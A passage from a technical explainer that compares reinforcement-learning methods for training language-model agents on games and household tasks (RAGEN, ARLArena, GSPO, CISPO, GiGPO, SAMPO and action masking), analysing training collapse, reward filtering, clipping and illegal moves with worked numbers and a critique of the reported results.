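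This example shows a loss of variety but not bad play, because Dragon is the right choice. However, such a model may play badly when the task changes. When the researchers swapped the payoffs behind the names, an agent trained to reason still succeeded 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for one trained to answer directly.

A loss of variety can also make GRPO's updates less informative, because GRPO ignores the size of the gap between rewards when a group contains only two different values. In Sokoban, each action subtracts 0.1 from the reward and solving the room adds 10. GRPO would still push failures with rewards of -1.0 and -0.9 apart as strongly as failures and successes, so a batch of nearly identical failures can change the policy as much as a batch with both successes and failures.

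RAGEN's published curves do not include illegal moves or malformed outputs, although training penalized malformed outputs. The nearest measure is the share of "effective" actions, which probably means actions that changed the position. In Sokoban, this share was 79.2% for the small model after training and 70.0% for the much larger GPT-4o without this training. There is no corresponding figure for the small model before training, so the comparison cannot show whether the small model drifted.

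### Training only on games with mixed results

StarPO-S, the remedy in RAGEN, combines changes to the data with changes to the update:

1. The model plays 16 rollouts from each of 8 starting states, and the training program calculates the standard deviation of the rewards for each state.
2. The program ranks the states and keeps those with the most varied results. The default is the top quarter, or 2 states and 32 rollouts.
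3. A critic estimates the advantages of the remaining rollouts, as in ordinary PPO.
4. The update has no KL penalty, and it clips asymmetrically, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28 on the importance ratio. A token that had a probability of 0.30 when sampled can now contribute until it reaches 0.384, instead of 0.36.

The filter is based on the idea that the model learns little from rooms it always solves or never solves. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping three quarters of the rollouts delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it for the rest of the run. Filtering had a weaker effect with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty and raising the upper clipping limit each also delayed collapse and increased the best success rate.

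However, the filter may also have worked by reducing the number of updates. With an update batch of 32, 128 rollouts give four gradient steps, three quarters of them give three, and half give two. If Wang and colleagues kept the update batch at 32, the unfiltered run collapsed after about 400 gradient steps and the three-quarters run after about 420. The run that kept half would have taken only 400 gradient steps by the end of training at step 200. A run that discarded rollouts at random would show how much of the benefit came from choosing which ones to keep.

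StarPO-S made training more stable, but it did not produce strong players. The trained agent solved 20.3% of Sokoban rooms and 21.8% of Frozen Lake games. In the same study, a model trained to imitate 1,000 solutions found by a search program solved 74.6% of Sokoban rooms and 23% of Frozen Lake games.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts per starting state while training on Sokoban, keeping the batch size fixed. Success on ordinary Sokoban rooms hardly changed, but on Frozen Lake, which the model had not trained on, success was 21.5% with four rollouts per state and 12.5% with one or two. Most of the other differences in this comparison are small enough to be chance, given 256 test games. Agents that reused a batch for five or ten updates learned more slowly and generalized worse than agents that played new games before every update.

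A filter based on the spread of rewards can discard the games that train the model to use the required format. Suppose one of 16 Frozen Lake rollouts is malformed and receives −0.1, while the other 15 fail in the correct format and receive 0. GRPO would give the malformed rollout the advantage of −3.87 calculated earlier, strongly discouraging that output. A state with one success worth 1 and 15 failures worth 0 has a hundred times the variance, so the filter would rank that state higher and might drop the one with the format error. In ARLArena, Wang and colleagues found that filtering can remove the signal for correct format. Dropping a group in which every rollout received the same penalty removes no such signal, because its advantages are all zero.

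### Reasoning that ignores the board

Entropy is one of RAGEN's warning signs, but it can stay high while the reasoning stops depending on the position. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They write the total variety of the model's reasoning $Z$ over all prompts $X$ as

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

$H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies for a given prompt, and the usual entropy curve approximates it. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much information the reasoning carries about its prompt.

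For example, suppose one model uses the same four stock arguments equally often in each of four positions. A second model uses a separate set of four for each position, sixteen in total, also equally often. Both have 2 bits of variety within each position, so an entropy curve would not distinguish them, but the mutual information between position and argument is zero for the first model and 2 bits for the second.

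To estimate the mutual information, the training program calculates the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning after every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning fits its position, the prompt that produced it should usually give the highest probability. With eight prompts, a fully collapsed model's reasoning would be matched to the right prompt only one time in eight. In the researchers' runs, this measure fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high.

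Across runs, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the success rate, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. The 0.39 correlation is modest, and individual runs can deviate a lot. In one comparison, the filtering method with the highest Sokoban success rate, 45%, had a matching rate of only 0.36. Filtering rollouts by length gave a matching rate of 0.91 but a success rate of 16%, and that run collapsed.

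#### Why the reasoning drifts

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to weak reward signals. When all the rollouts from a starting state earn similar rewards, the reward contributes little to the gradient. The KL penalty and entropy bonus contribute about the same amount regardless of how much rewards vary, so they then make up more of the update. The researchers confirmed this by sorting prompts into six groups by reward variance and measuring each part of the gradient.

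Their further claim that these added terms erase the dependence on the prompt is less certain. An entropy bonus could plausibly do so, because it rewards variety whether or not it suits the position. But a KL penalty pulls the policy toward a reference model whose reasoning responds to the prompt, so it should preserve some of that dependence. Changing the strength of either term mostly changed entropy and seldom changed the measured mutual information much.

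#### Keeping most of the variance

The filter in RAGEN-2 also ranks starting states by the variance of their rewards, but it keeps a varying number of them. It adds states from the top of the list until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. For example, if eight states have variances of 6, 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 16 and the threshold is 14.4. The first three add up to 14 and the first four to 15, so the filter keeps four. In one Sokoban experiment, it kept 3.2 of 8 states on average. As the model improves and more states give uniform results, the filter keeps fewer.

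The table gives the highest success rate during training for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Method | Game | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% |
| PPO | Frozen Lake | 67.0% | 77.9% |
| GRPO | Sokoban | 12.1% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | Frozen Lake | 70.9% | 67.9% |

The Frozen Lake rates are far higher than in the first RAGEN study partly because the ice was much less slippery, with only 2% of moves randomised. The size of the benefit from filtering is uncertain. It ranged from 8 to about 20 percentage points across comparisons with the same model on Sokoban, each with 8 starting states and 16 rollouts or the default settings. These are also peak rates, which a run can reach before it collapses.

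The benefit of filtering depends on some states having much more varied results than others. In a GRPO run on Frozen Lake, the variances were all fairly similar, and filtering lowered the success rate by 5 points. Random outcomes also weaken filtering, because luck can make rewards vary even when every rollout plays equally well. On Frozen Lake, the advantage of filtering disappeared once chance decided most moves.

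RAGEN-2 also provides a better test of whether the choice of games matters or only the amount of training. Four Sokoban runs each trained the model on a different quarter of the starting states, ranked by reward variance. The success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the quarter with the highest variance to the one with the lowest. Every run kept the same share of its data, so the choice of starting states affected how well the model learned.

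It is less clear that the choice of training data determines whether training collapses. In another comparison, training on the half of the states with the most varied rewards gave a success rate of 44%, and training on the half with the least varied rewards gave 29%. Neither run collapsed, while a run on all the data did, so training on less data may have helped prevent collapse. But filters based on length or entropy did not prevent it, so discarding data was not always enough.

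Unlike the first study, RAGEN-2 tracked whether outputs followed the required format. In some runs, almost all outputs did, while the reasoning had largely stopped depending on the prompt. A low rate of malformed outputs therefore does not rule out collapse, even though format compliance and the success rate fell together in the ARLArena run described earlier.

The study has no corresponding curve for illegal moves, which template collapse could plausibly make more common. In a tic-tac-toe position with four occupied squares, a player who picked a square at random without looking at the board would make an illegal move 44% of the time, even if every move were correctly formatted. The link to template collapse is an inference, because the action may still depend on the board even when the reasoning before it does not.

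### Credit for each player and each turn

Choosing which games to train on does not settle how to share the credit for a result. SPIRAL, the self-play study by Liu and colleagues, does this with the separate running averages mentioned earlier. After each game, the program updates the average $b$ for that game and role and subtracts it from the final reward $R$:

$$b\leftarrow\alpha b+(1-\alpha)R,\qquad A=R-b$$

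The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. Because the program updates $b$ before subtracting it, the advantage equals $\alpha$ times the difference between the reward and the old average. This shrinks every advantage slightly but never changes its sign.

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a reward of 0.4 and the second averages −0.4. Ignoring the small factor $\alpha$, a draw then gives the first player an advantage of −0.4, because it did worse than usual, and the second an advantage of 0.4, because it did better. If both roles shared one baseline, it would be close to zero, because the two players' rewards always sum to zero. Training would then reinforce most of the first player's outputs and discourage most of the second's, regardless of their quality.

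Liu and colleagues tested the method by removing the baseline. The model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it gave answers such as just "bet" in poker. Its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the baseline, the reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the score rose from 40% to 47%. The paper is inconsistent about when the reasoning was lost, giving within 100 training rounds in one place and after 200 steps in another.

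Removing the baseline is a fair test of whether separate baselines for each role matter, because a single baseline shared by both roles would be close to zero. A constant baseline for each role leaves the expected update unchanged, so the difference in results should come from gradient noise. Liu and colleagues also attribute the loss of reasoning to noisy gradients, though they do not show why noise should lead to short answers in particular.

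Such a short answer doesn't break the rules, since a bare "bet" is well formed and legal when a player may bet. Liu and colleagues do not plot illegal moves over training. In RAGEN, reasoning also became shorter without any change of roles, falling from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps in Sokoban. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reward for the final result does too little to distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

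SPIRAL still gives every turn by the same player in a game the same advantage. If a player tries an illegal move, recovers and wins, the update reinforces the illegal move along with the player's other moves. Over many games, the losses that follow such moves should correct this, but the estimate from any one game is misleading.

A critic can separate the turns by estimating the value $V(s_t)$ of the position before each one. Generalised advantage estimation, the method RAGEN uses with PPO, starts from the change in value at each step:

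$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how much later events count toward the advantage of the current action. A step in the formula can be either a token or a whole turn.

Suppose an agent in a state with value 0.6 makes an illegal move, which brings a penalty of 0.1, wastes a turn, and leaves the agent in a state with value 0.4. It then wins the game for a reward of 1. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the illegal move has an advantage of $-0.1+0.4-0.6=-0.3$, so training makes it less likely. With $\lambda=1$, the later win counts in full, so the advantage is $-0.1+1-0.6=0.3$ and training makes the illegal move more likely.

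If the critic is accurate, both settings give −0.3 on average, but $\lambda=1$ adds noise from each game's result. A low $\lambda$ reduces that noise but makes the update more sensitive to the critic errors described earlier. RAGEN used $\lambda=1$ in its main experiments, so a win counted fully toward every earlier action.

Wang and colleagues also tried estimating advantages for turns as well as for tokens. This improved results on Sokoban with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, as did a separate change that controlled which tokens entered the update. The comparison measured performance, not rule violations, so it doesn't show whether assigning credit by turn made the agent more likely to follow the rules. GiGPO, described earlier, also assigns credit to individual turns, by comparing actions taken in the same state.

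## Clipping, KL penalties and sequence masking compared

Developers use clipping, KL penalties and masks to limit how far a batch of rollouts can move the policy, which assigning credit to the right turn does not do. The studies that introduced the newer clipping methods tested them mainly on maths and programming. In ARLArena, Wang and colleagues compared them in one training program on ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and a maths task in which the model can run Python code.

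### A common starting point

Most of the runs used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. Before comparing methods, Wang and colleagues measured how three additions to plain GRPO affected success on ALFWorld. First training the model to imitate its own high-scoring rollouts added 20.7 percentage points. The format penalty described earlier added 7.3 points. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 added 18.1 points, although RAGEN's StarPO-S had gained stability by removing this penalty.

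Each gain is relative to the previous set-up, so making the changes in a different order might divide the total differently. On this task, the three gains from preparing GRPO well add up to 46 points, more than the 30 points gained by replacing GRPO with the best method in the later comparison, though the worst method scored 37 points below GRPO.

The search over each method's own settings came next and continued until the success rate varied little over the last fifth of training. This criterion has a weakness, because a run that has collapsed and stays near zero also meets it. Clipping can also be sensitive to the task. For GSPO, which clips whole outputs, the range chosen for WebShop was ten times as wide as for ALFWorld and a hundred times as wide as for the maths task.

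The program treats each turn of a game as a separate training sample, so one batch can supply many gradient steps. The ALFWorld runs used 16 starting prompts with 8 rollouts each. If every rollout lasts 30 turns, the batch contains 3,840 samples, and minibatches of 256 samples would give 15 gradient steps before the program collects new rollouts.

### Three ways to clip

GRPO clips each token separately, usually at importance ratios of 0.8 and 1.2, as described earlier.

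*MiniMax-M1* (2025) identifies a drawback of this rule. Words such as "However" and "Wait", which often begin a new line of reasoning, had low probabilities in the starting model. One update could raise their ratios above the limit, and clipping then excluded them from the rest of the 16 rounds of updates on that batch. The remedy, CISPO, puts a cap on the importance ratio as a weight but keeps every token in the update:

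$$\text{CISPO gradient}=\min(\rho,\,1+\varepsilon)\;A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

SAPO, the method by Gao and colleagues discussed earlier, multiplies the usual gradient by a smooth gate:

$$\text{SAPO gradient}=4p(1-p)\;\rho\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(\rho-1)}}$$

The gate equals 1 when the ratio is 1 and shrinks as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction, faster for larger $\tau$. Wang and colleagues call CISPO and SAPO "tolerant" because neither has a hard cut-off. The table gives the factor that multiplies the advantage and the gradient of the log-probability, using ARLArena's settings for the agent tasks.

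| Method | Punished token, ratio 0.9 | Punished token, ratio 0.5 | Punished token, ratio 0.1 | Rewarded token, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CISPO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| SAPO | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 1.57 |

SAPO restrains punished tokens only slightly more than CISPO. At ARLArena's value of $\tau=1.05$, SAPO's gate never falls below 0.77 for a token that is losing probability, so nearly all the reduction comes from the ratio. In the earlier four-move example, CISPO would take the second full-size step that GRPO's clipping blocks.

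GSPO clips whole outputs. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace the separate token ratios with their geometric mean:

$$s=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\rho_t\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

Suppose each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.05. GRPO clips none of them, because each is below 1.2, yet the whole output is about 131 times as probable as when the model wrote it ($1.05^{100}\approx131$). GSPO instead clips based on the geometric mean of the ratios, which is still 1.05, so it can apply the same limits to short and long outputs. On ALFWorld those limits were 0.997 and 1.004, so GSPO would drop all 100 tokens if the output had a positive advantage. Under these limits, such an output can become only about 1.5 times as probable before GSPO drops it.

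In a game, this rule limits changes to the whole output much more tightly than changes to the move. If the move token in a 300-token output becomes three times as probable while the reasoning keeps its old probability, the geometric mean is $3^{1/300}\approx1.0037$, which is inside the range. GRPO would have stopped updating the move at a ratio of 1.2. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the more general criticism that large shifts at a few tokens can disappear in the average. It also objects that GSPO discards an output's well-behaved tokens along with the others.

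In the original tests of GSPO, Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths and code. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, but the model still learned more with GSPO from the same amount of computing. They argue that a weight calculated from a single sampled token cannot correct for stale data and only adds noise.

The model in those tests was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. After each update, about 10% of the parts used for a given output changed, which made the token ratios jump. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GRPO reuse the original routing when calculating the ratios. GSPO trained stably without this step. Qwen3-4B is not a mixture of experts, so this benefit of GSPO does not arise in ARLArena.

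Importance weights may matter less than clipping. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), GSPO-style runs had almost the same learning curves with and without the weights. This is unsurprising if the clipping range is as narrow as in GSPO's own tests, because a weight between 0.9997 and 1.0004 barely changes the update.

### How the tolerant methods failed

On ALFWorld, CISPO and SAPO at first improved their success rates and adopted the required format faster than GRPO and GSPO, but they also moved further from the reference model. Near step 130, both runs collapsed. Their gradients and divergence exploded, and the share of correctly formatted outputs fell sharply. GSPO improved more gradually, and its gradients and divergence stayed steady. A comparison that ended at step 100 would probably have favoured CISPO and SAPO.

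The format curve does not count illegal moves. ARLArena's prompts list the actions available in the current state, which makes a legal choice easier, but an output with perfect tags can still name an action that is not on the list. In Sokoban, the list always contains all four directions, even when a wall blocks one.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues first counted the tokens whose ratios lay outside GRPO's usual limits. The stable run they examined had few such tokens, split fairly evenly between rewarded tokens above the upper limit and punished tokens below the lower one. As SAPO collapsed, the number grew quickly, and most of the new ones were punished tokens with low ratios.

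They then sorted whole outputs into eight groups by advantage (positive or negative), ratio (above or below 1) and entropy (high or low). During the collapse, outputs with a negative advantage and a ratio below 1 suddenly accounted for a much larger share of the divergence from the reference model, while entropy made less difference.

Training has punished these outputs, and the model has already become less likely to write them. Their growing number could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause, since a policy that changes abruptly for any reason gives a lower probability to many of its earlier outputs. Removing them from the update and checking whether the collapse still happens would test this.

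### Masking the punished outputs

Sequence masking sets an output's contribution to zero when two conditions hold:

$$M=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } s<e^{-\delta}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the output's token ratios, and $\delta$ sets how far $s$ may fall. Wang and colleagues compared the mask with two more familiar remedies: raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 and enlarging minibatches from 256 to 1,024. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld.

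| Change | CISPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.42% | 25.16% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 38.46% | 48.05% |
| Larger minibatches | 21.59% | 64.30% |
| Sequence mask | 78.88% | 76.92% |

Only the mask helped both methods, and it kept their gradients and divergence steady. This is good evidence that the punished, low-ratio outputs contributed to the collapse on ALFWorld. But the mask also reduces total updating, and there was no comparison run with an equal number of other outputs dropped.

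With the mask, both methods finished close to GSPO's 78.61%. This makes sense because the mask adds the half of GSPO's rule that they lack, which drops an output with a negative advantage once $s$ falls below its lower limit.

The stronger KL penalty raised SAPO's success by 23 points and lowered CISPO's by 16. The effects of larger minibatches differed even more between the two methods. The paper says that larger minibatches degrade performance, but its table shows that SAPO gained 39 points. Larger minibatches mean fewer gradient steps per batch, which may have protected SAPO from stale data while leaving CISPO with too few updates to learn the task. The study does not test this explanation.

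Wang and colleagues do not explain why these updates should produce malformed outputs, but the way GRPO assigns advantages suggests a possible cause. Every token of a losing output receives the same negative advantage, including the tags around the reasoning and the action. Winning outputs contain the same tags, so their positive advantages normally offset this effect. If training keeps pushing down the probabilities of losing outputs long after they have fallen, the negative updates can outweigh the positive ones and make the tags less likely. Researchers could check this by recording the probability of the tag tokens during a run.

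### Results on every task

The table gives success rates for every method compared. The last column comes from a repeat with Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld | Sokoban | WebShop | ALFWorld, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.36% | 83.90% | 57.71% | 50.92% |
| GRPO, loss averaged within each output first | 72.61% | 68.73% | 51.29% | 49.31% |
| SAPO | 25.16% | 30.25% | 52.10% | 1.93% |
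| CISPO | 54.42% | 26.02% | 54.71% | 30.83% |
| GSPO | 78.61% | 82.22% | 72.48% | 79.70% |
| GiGPO | 81.09% | 82.67% | 56.55% | 80.03% |
| EMPG | 57.91% | 79.16% | 64.32% | 71.48% |
| GRPO with filtering | 49.58% | 82.40% | 46.17% | 38.11% |
| GiGPO with filtering | 60.55% | 86.20% | 76.82% | 60.27% |
| SAMPO | 92.72% | 88.86% | 77.73% | 97.71% |

EMPG adjusts each turn's advantage according to how uncertain the model was when it wrote that turn. The filtering, GiGPO and SAMPO rows are explained below. The Sokoban runs used a version of the model that takes the board as an image, so their results are not comparable with RAGEN's text-based Sokoban results.

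The tolerant methods did badly on ALFWorld and Sokoban but came within six points of GRPO on WebShop, and matched it there with the larger model, at about 74%. GSPO clearly beat GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop and was slightly behind it on Sokoban. These results are strong evidence for clipping whole outputs on ALFWorld, where the advantage held at two model sizes. There is no such evidence on Sokoban, where ordinary token clipping was already stable.

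Small differences in this table mean little, because Wang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. The larger model scored 11 points lower than the smaller one with plain GRPO on ALFWorld, which suggests that single runs can vary a lot.

The paper also contradicts itself in several places:

- GRPO's success on ALFWorld is 62.36% in the main results and 72.61% in a later table. The second figure matches the variant that averages the loss within each output, so it may be a copying error. If it were correct, GSPO's lead over GRPO would shrink from 16 points to 6.
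- CISPO's success before masking is 54.12% in the text and 54.42% in the tables.
- SAMPO's success on WebShop is 77.73% in one table and 74.08% in another.
- SAMPO's average score is 59.55 in a caption and 60.21 in the table below it.

The averages also need care because they combine success percentages with task scores on other scales, such as GRPO's score of 3.70 on ALFWorld. The paper's headline gain of 25.2% for SAMPO over GRPO uses this mixed average. Averaging only the success rates on the three agent tasks gives 68.0% for GRPO and 86.4% for SAMPO.

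Other studies have used tolerant clipping without such failures. In *MiniMax-M1*, CISPO matched the maths accuracy of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in half as many training steps and without a KL penalty. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes using CISPO to train agents, again with no lower limit on the weight except zero. Gao and colleagues found the reverse of the ARLArena result for SAPO. In their maths training, GSPO and a stabilised version of GRPO collapsed early, while SAPO kept improving for longer.

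The number of gradient steps per batch may account for part of this conflict. Gao and colleagues divided each batch into four minibatches, and most of their token ratios stayed very close to 1, where SAPO's weak restraint matters little. A long household task divided into turns could produce several times as many steps and push the ratios much further from 1. But MiniMax-M1 used 16 rounds of updates per batch, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. ARLArena's finding that tolerant clipping causes collapse is best read as a result about two agent tasks at particular settings.

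### The staleness test

Wang and colleagues also varied the age of the data used in later updates by changing how many rollouts they collected at a time. They kept the minibatch size fixed so that the gradients wouldn't become noisier as the data got older. CANOPY's half-batch experiment had changed both the age of the data and the gradient noise.

| Staleness | ALFWorld success | Maths problems solved at the first attempt (AIME) |
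|---|---|---|
| Low | 60.80% | 26.95% |
| Medium | 58.38% | 24.22% |
| High | 52.71% | 19.53% |

Performance falls steadily on both tasks as the data get older. On ALFWorld, low, medium and high staleness mean 8, 16 and 32 groups of rollouts per batch. The main GRPO run also used 16 groups and reached 62.36%, four points above the medium result here. If the other settings were the same, chance differences between runs are larger than the gap between low and medium staleness, though the drop at high staleness is somewhat larger.

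The test supports collecting fresh games often, but it does not completely isolate staleness, because a larger batch with the same minibatch size also means more gradient steps between rounds of play. The reported results do not include rule violations, so they do not support any particular claim about illegal moves.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

GiGPO changes the advantage instead of the clipping. It adds a second term to GRPO's whole-episode advantage $A_i$:

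$$A'_{i,k}=A_i+\omega\,A_{\text{step}}$$

For turn $k$, $A_{\text{step}}$ is the action's discounted return, standardised across the actions that rollouts took from the same state, as described earlier. Its weight is $\omega$.

This design may discourage illegal moves even without a penalty. Suppose an agent makes an illegal move that the game ignores, then plays a legal move from the unchanged state and wins four turns later. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 5% per turn, the legal move's return is $0.95^4\approx0.81$ and the illegal move's is $0.95^5\approx0.77$. GRPO gives both the same credit for the win. If these are the only two actions recorded from that state, GiGPO's second term is −1 for the illegal move and +1 for the legal one. The effect requires the program to match the two states, and ARLArena does not confirm it because it has no count of illegal moves.

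On ALFWorld, GiGPO's success rate was 19 points higher than GRPO's with the smaller model and 29 points higher with the larger one. On Sokoban and WebShop, it scored about a point lower than GRPO. The evidence that state-based advantages improve performance therefore comes mostly from ALFWorld, a long task in which rollouts often return to the same rooms and cupboards.

### Filtering before the model has learned the format

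ARLArena's filter removes groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and collects new groups to replace them. Because it considers only success and failure, it can remove the signal for correct format, as RAGEN's filter can. For example, if all eight rollouts in a group fail early in training, and two of them also lose 0.1 for malformed output, GRPO would give those two an advantage of −1.73 and the other six 0.58. These advantages would train the model toward the correct format, but the filter discards the group.

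The training curves fit this account. When Wang and colleagues added the filter to GRPO, correct format became less stable on both ALFWorld and WebShop, and success fell by about 12 points. Format stayed stable when they used the filter with GiGPO. They attribute this to GiGPO's more varied advantages, which leave some format signal in the remaining groups.

They conclude that combining filtering with GiGPO improves both stability and performance. On WebShop it raised success from 56.55% to 76.82%, and Sokoban improved by 3.5 points. On ALFWorld, however, the filter lowered GiGPO's success from 81.09% to 60.55%, and the larger model's success fell by about the same amount, so a stable format evidently did not prevent this loss.

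SAMPO combines the filter and GiGPO's advantage estimates with GSPO's clipping. It had the highest success rate on all three agent tasks. Its lead was largest on ALFWorld tasks that require the agent to find and place two objects, where it succeeded 88% of the time, against 59% for GiGPO and 49% for GSPO.

The "GiGPO with filtering" row is SAMPO with token-level clipping. Compared with that row, SAMPO's whole-output clipping adds 32 points on ALFWorld, but only 2.7 on Sokoban and 0.9 on WebShop. No run combined GSPO's clipping with GiGPO's advantages without the filter. Filtering hurt GiGPO on ALFWorld, so SAMPO might do as well or better there without it.

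### A KL penalty towards the policy that played

The KL penalty in ARLArena pulls the policy towards a frozen copy of the starting model. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises distance from the policy that generated the rollouts. This reference changes whenever a newer version of the model starts generating them, so the penalty limits staleness but still lets the policy move far from the starting model over the course of training.

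Their method also corrects an error that stale data introduce. With fresh data, adding the same constant to every advantage leaves the average update unchanged. This is no longer true once the current policy $\pi$ differs from the policy $\mu$ that played the games. If every option receives the advantage $A$ and the update has no importance weights, the average change in an option's logit is

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}[\Delta z_i]=\alpha A\,(\mu_i-\pi_i)$$

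The update pulls the policy $\pi$ back towards $\mu$ when $A$ is positive and pushes it further away when $A$ is negative, with a push that grows as $\pi$ gets further from $\mu$. After one punished step in the four-move example, the first move has probability 0.5 under $\mu$ and 0.326 under $\pi$. Punishing all four moves equally, with a step size of 1, would lower the first move's logit by another 0.174, even though equal punishments carry no information about which move is better.

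Importance weights remove this effect, but capping them brings part of it back. With CISPO's cap of 1.2, the first move's logit would still fall by about 0.025. The same feedback may contribute to the ARLArena collapses, which also involved punished outputs that were already losing probability, though neither study makes this connection.

Score centering, an earlier method, removes the error by subtracting the average update that a constant advantage would produce. Bai and colleagues found that this is not enough when the policy moves far from the one that played the games. The action values also become outdated, because the current policy would continue the game differently after the same action. Adding the KL penalty limits how outdated they become.

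With capped weights, the combined method scored highest on all six agent tasks, which included games, shopping and software engineering. On AppWorld, its average score was 14.3% higher than score centering alone. On BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, it scored 9.9 times as high as the best competing method, which combined importance weights with PPO-style clipping. A ratio this large may mostly mean that the competing methods hardly learned the task. The training curves average three random seeds, which is stronger evidence than the single runs in most comparisons of this kind.

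These results suggest that a KL penalty's reference matters as well as its strength. In ARLArena, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model would have limited useful learning as well as harmful drift, which could be why CISPO scored 16 points lower with it. But Çağatan and Akgün's stable summarisation runs used a fixed reference, so the right choice of reference depends on the task. Higher scores don't show that the agents broke fewer rules.

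### Safeguards for very small models

Clipping and KL penalties depend on the training program calculating probabilities correctly. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, studied failures in which it miscalculated them. They trained five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on stories, news and encyclopedia text, using PPO and a learned reward model. Each episode was a single piece of text, so the experiments involved no games or illegal moves.

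Some versions of the training software silently froze the parameters that PPO was supposed to adjust, so training ran without changing the model. Another problem came from bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits. Around −10, bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so rounding a log-probability there can noticeably alter an importance ratio. In models below 200 million parameters, ratios exceeded a million within the first few updates. That requires an error of about 14 in the difference between two log-probabilities, so rounding errors must also have built up inside the network or in sums over many tokens. Using a more precise format throughout PPO training removed the problem.

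A similar mismatch stopped the reward from rising in *MiniMax-M1*. The generation and training software assigned different probabilities to the same tokens until the developers used higher numerical precision for the model's last layer.

Haque and colleagues added three safeguards against sudden collapse:

1. Reward whitening rescales the rewards in a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then limits them to between −3 and 3.
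2. The program skips a minibatch if its average importance ratio exceeds 5.
3. The program saves the trainable parameters before each update and restores them if any parameter becomes infinite or undefined.

In a game, clipping whitened rewards would weaken the correction of rare violations. If one of 32 outputs breaks a rule and the other 31 earn the same higher reward, whitening gives the violation a reward of −5.57, and clipping changes this to −3. The update is less abrupt, but the model also learns less from its only example of the violation.

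The other two safeguards would probably have missed the ARLArena collapse. It came mainly from punished outputs with low ratios, which lower a minibatch's average ratio instead of raising it above 5. Restoring parameters helps only after a numerical breakdown, and a model can write nothing but malformed moves while all its parameters are still finite. Someone training an agent could also monitor the violation rate and return to an earlier checkpoint when it jumps, though Zheng and colleagues found that restarting from a checkpoint often failed to rescue their collapsed GRPO runs.

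All 15 combinations of model and text completed their 250 PPO steps. Three had a statistically significant gain in reward, one had a significant loss, and the smallest model did not improve on any text. Stable training therefore did not guarantee learning. Haque and colleagues suggest that PPO helps only when the model already writes fluently and the reward distinguishes good text from bad.

The researchers tested the safeguards by comparing three set-ups for one model on one collection of stories. The first had frozen parameters and learned nothing. The second unfroze them but had no reference model, and failed on the first minibatch. The third had all the fixes and finished. Because the second and third differed in several ways, the comparison does not show which safeguard prevented the failure. The software released with the study includes a version for agents that act over many turns,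 which the researchers have not tested.

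## Restricting the model to legal moves

Clipping, KL penalties and sequence masks limit how training changes the policy, but they do not stop the model from choosing an illegal move. If a program can list the legal moves, developers can use that list as an action mask, which prevents the model from choosing any other move. There are four common ways to do this.

| Method | What it needs | Calculation | Guarantee | Main cost |
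|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking before the softmax | One network output per action and a list of legal actions | Softmax over the legal actions only | A legal action, if the list is right | Working out the list every turn |
| Scoring every legal action | The legal actions written as text | Probability of each action's text, divided by the total | An action from the list | One scoring run per action |
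| Blocking tokens | A way to tell which next tokens can still lead to an allowed output | Softmax over those tokens at every step | An output of the allowed form | A check at every token, and a distorted choice between outputs |
| Listing moves in the prompt | The legal actions written as text | Ordinary generation | None | A longer prompt |

### Removing illegal moves before the softmax

Game-playing networks other than language models usually have one output for each action. The program replaces the logit of every illegal action with a large negative number, such as −100 million, and then applies the softmax, which gives those actions a probability of practically zero.

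The earlier four-move example had three legal moves with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and an illegal move with 0.1. A mask changes these to 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 and 0. If the agent plays the first move and loses, an update with a step size of 1 lowers that move's logit by 0.444 and raises the other two legal logits by 0.333 and 0.111. The illegal move's logit does not change, whereas it rose by 0.1 without the mask.

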